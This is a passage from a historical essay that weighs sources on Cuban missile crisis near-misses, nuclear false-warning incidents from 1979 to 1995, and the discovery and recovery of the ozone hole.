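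The incident began with a navigation error, and the barriers to escalation were mostly physical. The U-2 flew higher than the Soviet fighters could climb, and the American and Soviet fighters never met. A radio operator in Alaska also helped Maultsby work out which way to turn. No Soviet commander treated the plane as the start of an attack, though Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that someone could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. The fighters might have fought if they had met, but Soviet leaders would have been much less likely to launch a nuclear war over one aircraft that was flying away.

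### The submarine B-59

The third incident involved B-59, one of the four submarines on their way to Cuba. Its captain was Valentin Savitsky. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also aboard.

American commanders dropped practice depth charges, explosives about the size of hand grenades, to signal Soviet submarines to surface and identify themselves. When McNamara explained this to the ExCom on October 24, Robert Kennedy noted that those minutes were "the time of greatest worry to the President."

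The signal was safe only if the crews knew what it meant. The State Department sent the procedure to Moscow, but the National Security Archive (2012) reports that the submarine commanders later said they never received it. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, accepts a rival account in which Moscow radioed the procedure to the submarines on October 25 and Savitsky received it. If Drent is right, Savitsky had been told about the signal but, after hours of pursuit, no longer trusted that he was hearing it.

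Drent reconstructs the pursuit from American logs. An aircraft detected B-59 early on October 27. In mid-afternoon another saw its snorkel, the tube through which a submerged submarine draws air for its engines. Three helicopters joined the hunt, followed by three destroyers, all of which dropped charges. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, so it could not outrun its pursuers. It surfaced that evening and, according to the log of the destroyer *Cony*, answered a signal lamp at 9:20 p.m.

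Accounts differ on exactly what Savitsky ordered. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) describe two in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. In the first, which they take from a 2002 book by the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, Savitsky ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov may have narrowly averted a launch by refusing to permit it. In the second, which they attribute to a 2005 article by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya (they date it to 2007), Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine was never close to launching.

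Both summaries are more definite than the works they rely on. Mozgovoi's source was Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov says the temperature aboard was at least 45°C and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. After an explosion stronger than the earlier ones, Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to prepare it. He shouted that war might already have started, and that they would die but sink the Americans. Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe a vote or anyone vetoing a launch.

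The other account also doesn't fit the description "never close" very well. Savranskaya (2005) concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the Cuban missile crisis* that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

Burr and Blanton report that the captains of the other submarines, who knew Savitsky, doubted Orlov and did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. The headlines did not mention these doubts. In October 2002 the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted Thomas Blanton, one of the two editors, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world."

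Documents released since then place the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced rather than while it was submerged. The National Security Archive (2022) published an English translation of Arkhipov's only known public statement about the incident, *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997. According to Arkhipov, American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the surfaced submarine's conning tower, shone searchlights on it and fired cannon. He said a captain might have dived by instinct, and then nobody aboard would have asked whether the planes were firing at the submarine or past it. But the lights blinded Savitsky, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the shots were going past. Arkhipov left out his own role, and he mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting the headline of a newspaper article he had come to rebut.

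Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave Savranskaya details in 2012 that Arkhipov had omitted. He said that Savitsky did call for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

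Ketov was not on B-59. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) explains that he and Arkhipov's wife, Olga, both heard the story from Arkhipov, so their accounts come from a single source. Two B-59 officers, one of whom commanded a torpedo unit, also later wrote that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but neither saw what happened on the tower. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention an incident on B-59. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that they meant to hide it, which is plausible, but the report would look the same if nothing serious had happened.

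American records confirm that aircraft repeatedly illuminated the submarine, but Drent considers the claim about gunfire not credible because the carrier planes over B-59 had no guns. If he is right, Arkhipov either mistook something else for gunfire or exaggerated.

The accounts differ on where Savitsky gave the order and on whether the torpedo officer received it. Savitsky may have lost his temper twice. Orlov and Ketov agree that he thought war might have begun, that he wanted the nuclear torpedo, and that he gave up the idea soon after Arkhipov spoke to him. On that reading, the initiating event was a set of American signals and illumination runs that an exhausted crew could mistake for an attack, and the barrier to a launch was Savitsky's second thoughts, with Arkhipov's help.

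The evidence about the remaining barriers is also mixed. Mozgovoi's sources told him that the captains could fire the nuclear torpedo only on a special order from the defence minister, but according to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, they had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. Each nuclear torpedo had its own officer. When Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of the submarine B-130, ordered his prepared, its officer warned him that the crew could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later told his men that he had never meant to fire it, because "we would go up with it if we did." The story comes from Peter Huchthausen, a retired American naval officer whose book Drent finds partly unreliable, but the claim that the explosion would also destroy the submarine is sound. The warhead had a yield of about 15 kilotons, roughly that of the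 Hiroshima bomb, and the destroyers hunting B-59 were very near.

If Savitsky had fired, he would probably have destroyed American ships nearby. The carrier *Randolph* was about 13 miles away, slightly beyond the torpedo's range of 19 kilometres (about 12 miles). Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have answered with nuclear weapons, and its carriers had nuclear depth charges aboard. We can only guess whether a nuclear exchange at sea would have spread to cities. Arkhipov's determination would have done little to prevent an accident, which Orlov thought was a greater danger than a deliberate launch, given the state of the men and machines.

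### A launch order on Okinawa

Some researchers add a fourth incident for October 27. *The Okinawa missiles of October*, a 2015 article by Aaron Tovish in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, tells the story of John Bordne, who served as an airman at a nuclear missile site on Okinawa, a Japanese island that the United States then occupied. Bordne's shift began at midnight on October 28, which was 11 a.m. on October 27 in Washington. Several hours later, he said, his crew received a coded order to launch its missiles.

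According to Bordne, the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, hesitated because the alert level had not risen to DEFCON 1, the highest, as it should have before a launch, and because three of his crew's four assigned targets were outside the Soviet Union. Bassett asked for confirmation, and the order turned out to be a mistake. If Bordne's account is accurate, the initiating event was a mistaken transmission, and the barrier was an officer who noticed that the order did not fit the situation.

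The story closely resembles that of B-59, in that a junior commander refuses to start a nuclear war and the public learns about it decades later. The evidence for it is much weaker, however. In interviews for Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*, six airmen who had served at the Okinawa sites disputed Bordne's story. Air Force historians looked for a record of the incident and found none. Bassett had died before the story came out, so he could not confirm it.

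Bordne's account has some support. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, draws on testimony from more than one veteran. Tovish suggested that other crews might have sensed that something had happened without learning the details. The lack of a record is weaker evidence against his account than it would be for a civilian incident, because the Air Force would have had good reason to keep such a mistake secret.

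Bordne may have misremembered the alert level. He recalled the sites being at DEFCON 2, one step below the highest alert. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, did go to DEFCON 2, but the Okinawa missiles belonged to a different command, which by most accounts stayed at DEFCON 3. After fifty years, Bordne could have been wrong about the alert level and still have remembered the launch order correctly, but the error would affect a central part of his story because Bassett's reason for doubting the order depended on the alert level.

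American logs match the Russian witnesses' accounts of where B-59 was, when it was there, and the pressure it was under. No document similarly supports the account of the Okinawa incident, and most of the known witnesses say it did not happen. The Okinawa incident should not count as a near miss unless the Air Force releases a message log or other record that supports it.

### The odds of war

Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him between one in three and even. He did not explain how he reached this estimate. He did not know about the nuclear torpedoes or the tactical weapons in Cuba, so his estimate could not include the danger they posed.

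Bundy thought the risk of nuclear war had been much lower, though perhaps as high as one in a hundred. He argued in 1988 that neither leader considered such a war remotely acceptable, and later evidence supports that claim. Notes from a Soviet leadership meeting on October 25 show that Khrushchev was already prepared to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. On the evening of October 27, Kennedy sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the American missiles in Turkey would also be removed. According to Dean Rusk, then secretary of state, Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose a public trade if the private offer failed. Khrushchev also had strong reason to avoid a fight because the United States had far more long-range nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

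The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because Kennedy was talking about war and Bundy about nuclear war. Suppose the chance of an American attack on Cuba was one in four, and the chance that it would lead to the use of nuclear weapons was one in five. The chance of both would be one in twenty, well below Kennedy's range but five times Bundy's figure. No record gives either probability, and the second depends mostly on what Pliyev's officers would have done with their tactical weapons if the Americans had bombed them.

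Kennedy's estimate was probably too high as a forecast of what he and Khrushchev would choose to do, since both wanted to end the crisis peacefully and were willing to make concessions. But Bundy's argument covers only the decisions that reached the two leaders. Soviet generals shot down Anderson without asking Moscow, Maultsby crossed the Soviet border by accident, and Savitsky could not reach his headquarters at all. Bundy published his estimate of one in a hundred before the public knew about the torpedoes or the tactical warheads, and both are reasons to think it was too low.

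## False warnings of missile attack, 1979 to 1995

Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to reconsider during the Cuban missile crisis, but a missile takes only about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Both countries therefore built networks of satellites, radars and computers to detect an attack soon after it began, but these networks also raised false alarms.

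### From sensor to president

After two false alarms in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that American satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and radars then tracked the missile itself. A natural event that resembles the heat of a rocket is unlikely to produce a matching radar track, so each type of sensor was a check on the other.

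The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD sent its results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and one type of coastal radar sent data directly to all four posts. The remaining sensors sent data only to NORAD, so the other three posts had to rely on its messages for that information.

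Officers assessed a possible attack in up to three stages. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the four posts compared their information. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, who could order precautions such as preparing aircraft for takeoff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had called one by the time the senators wrote their report.

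According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile launched from Soviet territory, and the northern radars about 15, but coastal radars gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a missile launched from a submarine. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, understood that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. If the missile came from a submarine, that time could run out before the officers had finished conferring.

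At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon phoned Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, to tell him of a launch off the coast of Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom recalls that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes." A radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

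Missile flight times limit a president's time to decide only if the country wants to be able to fire before the attacking warheads land. American war plans have included that option since the late 1970s, because an attack could destroy missiles in their silos. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, argues that the option is not worth the risk. He calculates that even if the United States lost all 450 of its land-based missiles, its submarines would still carry 1,050 warheads, enough to deter anyone. Officials usually reply that a president should have every option available.

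### How often the alarm went off

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over 18 months:

| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences | Missile attack conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 | 0 |

The total of 3,850 display conferences overstates the danger. Of these, 3,703 were routine and dealt with launches that threatened nobody, other sources of heat, and changes to the sensors. The other 147, about two a week, dealt with possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference.

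One of those four came in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine crew fired four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists a fifth threat assessment conference, held on June 6, 1980. This is probably a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level.

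Computer faults are harder to count because NORAD kept no records of them before June 1980. Its officials thought that their equipment generated false data two or three times a year. In 1985, auditors testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had addressed the known problems but false events had continued.

### A simulated attack, November 1979

On the morning of November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles displayed at 1,400. The same picture appeared at the other command posts. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and ten fighters took off. The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

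In a top-secret memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*, Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter what had stopped the alarm. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. The conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment that no attack was under way eight minutes after the first test data.

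Sources disagree about how far the military response went. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bombers prepared for takeoff. Wright, writing for the same organisation, gives a similar account. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Although Brown had a reason to reassure the president, his account is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the incident and others in the government could easily have exposed a false statement.

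The cause is also less clear than in the usual story, where a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD was testing software with a simulated attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning system. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote in a letter, since published by the National Security Archive, that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

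Robert Gates, later the head of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski with a phone call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. According to Gates, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. These famous calls have usually been dated to the alarm of November 9, 1979, but they probably took place on June 3, 1980, the date given in Kimball (2019). The November alarm came in mid-morning in Washington, while the June one began at 2:26 a.m. The fault that caused the June alarm put twos in place of zeros, which also looks like the source of the 2,200 figure.

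Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, read about the November alarm in the press and sent Carter a secret message calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger." An American alert might have shown up on Soviet warning systems and caused a Soviet alert. When reporters later asked about such a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Twos in place of zeros, June 1980

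NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the early summer of 1980, some of the zeros began changing to twos at random, which investigators blamed on a faulty 46-cent chip.

In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown gave Carter a timeline. On May 28 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On June 3 the screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, within seconds, 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. After six minutes the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen also began to show an attack, including 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

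NORAD's own screens stayed clear because their data came by another route. Its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else, so when SAC phoned to ask about the attack, they did not know what SAC meant. Officers at all the posts soon concluded that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts had different numbers.

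The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off precautions, including the takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. SAC stood its crews down 33 minutes after the first false display.

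Three days later, the erroneous twos reappeared while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. A program change meant to catch them failed, and bomber crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. People had corrected the computer error, and starting a bomber's engines is far short of ordering it to attack. The evidence supports their conclusion about the events as they happened. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, objects that the same faults could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis.

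By a rough calculation, such a coincidence was unlikely in a quiet period. The 147 possible threats came about once every 3.7 days, so if they arrived at random, one would begin during about one in 180 half-hour alarms. The coincidences that worry Sagan would be more likely in a crisis, when both sides move their forces and hold more tests and exercises. They could also do the most harm then, because officers are readier to believe a warning.

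### Petrov's five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow, reported that the United States had launched a missile at the Soviet Union, and then reported four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his commanders. Tensions were high after September 1, when the Soviet military shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard.

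The warning came from a satellite network called Oko, which had entered regular military service only the year before. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with a satellite's orbit and resembled the flames of rocket launches. When the operators checked the satellite, it appeared to be working properly, because the check could find broken equipment but not a designer's mistaken assumption about what the sensor would see. Engineers later corrected the error by comparing the data with readings from a satellite in a different orbit.

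Petrov decided the warning was false. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. He also distrusted the new system, which people had questioned before. Ground radar showed nothing even after several minutes, but it could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so at first this was weak evidence. By most accounts, he told his commanders it was a false alarm before he could have known this. In other accounts, he reported nothing until later. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the country's missile defences, said he was the first to hear Petrov's report. Petrov recalled that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not filling in the log.

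A Union of Concerned Scientists fact sheet gives two versions of the procedure Petrov was supposed to follow. In one, the rules required him to recommend a launch, and in the other they required him only to report an incoming attack. If he had reported an attack, the report would still have had to pass through his commanders and the General Staff to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, and any of them could have doubted it.

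Some accounts hold that Soviet strategy called for immediate retaliation once the warning system detected missiles. Russia's mission to the United Nations denied this in 2006, saying that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would ever consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source. The mission had an interest in making Russian weapons look safe, but Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has also argued that the Soviet command would have waited for confirmation from a source other than the satellites.

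Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied both countries' command systems, thought this was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He believed people throughout the Soviet system, not just its leaders, expected an attack and were ready to retaliate very quickly. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew Andropov, feared a false report might have persuaded the leadership to strike first.

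Blair and Kalugin give good reasons to think that a report of attack would have been dangerous, but not that it would probably have led to war. War would have required Andropov to order a nuclear attack over five missiles that only one new system had detected. If Soviet radars gave roughly as much warning as American ones, they would have shown no missiles about 15 minutes before the expected impact, and Soviet officers had good reason to wait for the radar results. Petrov was an important safeguard, and without him the alarm would have reached people under much greater pressure. But the claim that he alone prevented a war goes too far, because nobody knows how the later safeguards would have held.

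### A research rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected it and thought its flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile might have been the start of a larger attack. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who opened the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch.

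No equipment had failed. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. Russian officials decided within minutes that there was no attack because the satellite network showed no launches from American missile fields.

This is the only one of the four cases in which the alarm is known to have reached a national leader while it was still going on. It may have been less serious than that suggests, because Yeltsin had no wish for war and relations with Washington were fairly good. The next day he announced that he had used the briefcase for the first time. He was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have welcomed a chance to appear in command.

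The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, citing a 2013 book by the journalist Eric Schlosser rather than Russian records. Its similar claim about American forces in 1979 conflicts with Brown's memorandum, so this claim also needs better evidence.

### Systems in service before they were ready

In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff required NORAD to use a standard type of military computer that was not designed to process data as they arrived. According to the GAO, the shortage of capacity forced NORAD to postpone 49 requirements for missile warning. GAO auditors pointed out the problems in 1978, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, according to their testimony in *Missile System Review* (1981). The simulated attack appeared on the system's screens about two months later.

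The auditors blamed the alarms on faulty procedures and a lack of checks on outgoing messages. They did not blame weak computers, though the timing suggests a possible link. NORAD was still developing the software and had nowhere else to test it, so its staff ran tests on equipment connected to the live warning system. After the November alarm, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million.

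The June alarms exposed a different oversight, which was that the designers had not allowed for chip failures, although these are common. They tested the line with attack warnings that listed no missiles, so a single failed chip could turn a routine message into a report of thousands. NORAD afterwards changed the message format, added error checks and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. It could have taken all of these precautions before the system entered service.

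The NORAD computers and the Oko satellites both produced their best-known false alarms within about a year of entering service. In each case, users discovered the fault when the system falsely warned of an attack. Later problems had other causes. By 1985 the auditors were warning that NORAD's equipment was becoming obsolete and hard to maintain, and the Norwegian rocket alarmed the operators of a radar that was working correctly. Blair reported that American warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alerts, which suggests that the repairs helped.

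### When to disbelieve a warning

The American officers of 1979 and 1980 are a better example than Petrov of why people should overrule machines, because they checked NORAD's messages against data straight from the sensors and saw that the messages could not be right. Petrov, who has become an example of this, had no such data at first, so he relied on what he knew about the system and what he expected from an attacker. If the United States had opened a war with a few missiles, perhaps to destroy Soviet command posts, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

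His scepticism was still reasonable. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also raises one convincing false alarm a year, and the chance of an attack in any year is one in a hundred. Only about one alarm in a hundred would then be real. An officer who disbelieved every alarm would nearly always be right, but would also dismiss the warning of a real attack.

Brown told Carter that the June failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the stray data so well could have recognised a genuine attack that followed it. After November 1979, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

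The most useful change was a small one at SAC. Before June 1980, the duty officer had orders to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. This took a little longer, but he no longer had to choose between trusting the computer and trusting his instincts.

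## The ozone layer and the chemicals that damaged it

Unlike the attacks reported in the nuclear false alarms, the damage to the ozone layer was real, and it continued for years without any alarm. The cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that companies began selling around 1930 as coolants for refrigerators. CFCs did not burn, were barely toxic and reacted with almost nothing, so manufacturers later also used them in spray cans, air conditioners and foams.

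Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 km above the ground, where it absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. With less ozone, more of this radiation reaches the surface, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

### One chlorine atom, many ozone molecules

Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms (Cl), which attack ozone (O3) in two steps:

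Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A loose oxygen atom then bonds with the one the chlorine took, which frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. By a common estimate, one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. It would destroy far more if it did not spend most of its time in compounds that don't react with ozone, such as hydrogen chloride.

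Those compounds release their chlorine over Antarctica in winter. A ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air above the continent, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere at temperatures below about −80°C. According to the Nobel Foundation's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, reactions on the cloud particles free large quantities of chlorine and bromine, and the ozone loss increases when sunlight returns in spring. Free oxygen atoms are scarce there, so in the second step two ClO molecules join instead, and sunlight splits the pair into oxygen and free chlorine.

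### Forty-four years to a warning

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, built an instrument that could detect traces of CFCs. Physics Today (1995) reports that in 1973 he showed that roughly all the CFCs ever produced were still in the atmosphere. Lovelock thought the chemicals would be useful for tracing air movement and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where CFCs would eventually go, and in June 1974 they published their warning that the gases could destroy ozone. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls sending an early copy to Paul Crutzen in Stockholm, who invited him to lecture on it. Crutzen had shown only a few years earlier, in 1970, that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar cycle, an idea Rowland and Molina needed for their work.

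Some governments acted on the theory alone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. According to a Nobel Foundation press release, international negotiations became urgent only in 1985, when Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported what became known as the ozone hole. October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 to about 200 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead.

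Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, while researchers were still flying aircraft into the ozone hole to find out whether chlorine had caused it. The treaty at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

The length of the detection lag depends on when the harm began. Molina and Rowland's warning came about 44 years after the first sales, and the report of the hole came about 55 years after them. But early emissions were small, and the Antarctic loss became large enough to see only in the late 1970s, less than ten years before the report.

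Early warning mattered for prevention because CFCs could not be recovered once they had escaped. CFC-12, one of the most widely used, stays in the atmosphere for about a century. Production of the two main CFCs grew by more than 10 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, fast enough that the total ever made would double about every seven years. If that growth had continued, a warning in 1981 instead of 1974 would have come after about twice as much CFC had been produced.

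### The satellite that saw the hole

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had measured ozone over all of Antarctica since late 1978, and its instruments recorded the hole. An American Geophysical Union blog post (AGU 2009) says scientists dismissed the readings as bad data, while in a popular version of the story a computer threw them away.

According to the NASA team's later account, the software kept the readings but flagged values below 180 Dobson units as probable errors. In 1984, the team compared the flagged values with readings from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed much more ozone. The ground readings later turned out to be wrong, but the comparison had made the true values look false. In 1979, by contrast, a second set of sensors had correctly shown American officers that a reported attack was false.

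Farman's group also suspected their instrument at first. But they had measurements from the same place going back to 1957, and a replacement instrument confirmed the ozone loss. The NASA team were still preparing to present their results when the British paper appeared.

Both groups had good reason to doubt what they saw, because theory predicted nothing like it. In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy only 2 to 4 percent of the world's ozone, a lower estimate than in its earlier reports. The models behind such estimates left out the reactions on polar clouds. The designers of the Castle Bravo test had made the same kind of mistake when they overlooked an important reaction.

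### Eighty years to recover

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, helps produce a full scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to the 2022 assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The Antarctic recovery would come 79 years after the treaty. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the next full report is due at the end of 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

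The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend, because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak. To separate recovery from the effects of weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, compared satellite data with simulations by month and altitude. They found the pattern that falling levels of ozone-depleting substances should produce.

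The treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products is a weak point. Negotiators had assumed that only about 0.5 percent of these chemicals would leak and that their use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* that found that this use rose 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent leaks. The study estimates that, at current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Recovery would therefore have come in about 2066 without the delay, but the 2022 assessment gives about 2040 for the same region, so the study and the assessment probably measure recovery differently.

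New emissions can also go unnoticed for years, even when scientists know what to look for. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although the treaty had banned its production worldwide from 2010. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them.

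### If industry had chosen bromine

In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) said that if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole could have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s. He thought this would probably have happened before chemists had the knowledge or techniques to identify the problem. In the abstract of another lecture, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, he called mankind "very lucky."

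The chemistry supports his main point. In today's stratosphere, a bromine atom destroys about 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. Sunlight quickly breaks up the compounds that store bromine, so at any time about half of it is in forms that can destroy ozone, even without polar clouds.

But the factor of 60 would not fully apply in Crutzen's imagined world. One of the fastest ozone-destroying reactions needs both bromine and chlorine, and without CFCs the stratosphere would have had only its small natural supply of chlorine. Many bromine compounds also break down sooner. Replacing both chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with bromine gives halon 1202, which lasts only two or three years in the air, so much of it would never reach the stratosphere. Halon 1301, which has a single bromine atom and lasts about 70 years, would have been more dangerous. Companies did sell it, mostly for fire extinguishers,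 and it does at least ten times as much damage to ozone per kilogram as CFC-11.

Cost might also have limited the damage, since bromine is much scarcer than chlorine and more expensive. Industry therefore had commercial reasons to prefer chlorine, but the choice was still lucky in Crutzen's sense, because those reasons had nothing to do with the ozone layer.

His claim about detection needs a qualification. Scientists could measure total ozone from the ground in the 1920s, and by 1957 they had a worldwide network of instruments. They would probably have noticed a large loss over Europe or North America well before the end of the 1970s. Finding the cause would have been much harder, because they would have had to detect minute amounts of bromine compounds and work out reactions that nobody had yet studied in the stratosphere.

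### A world without controls

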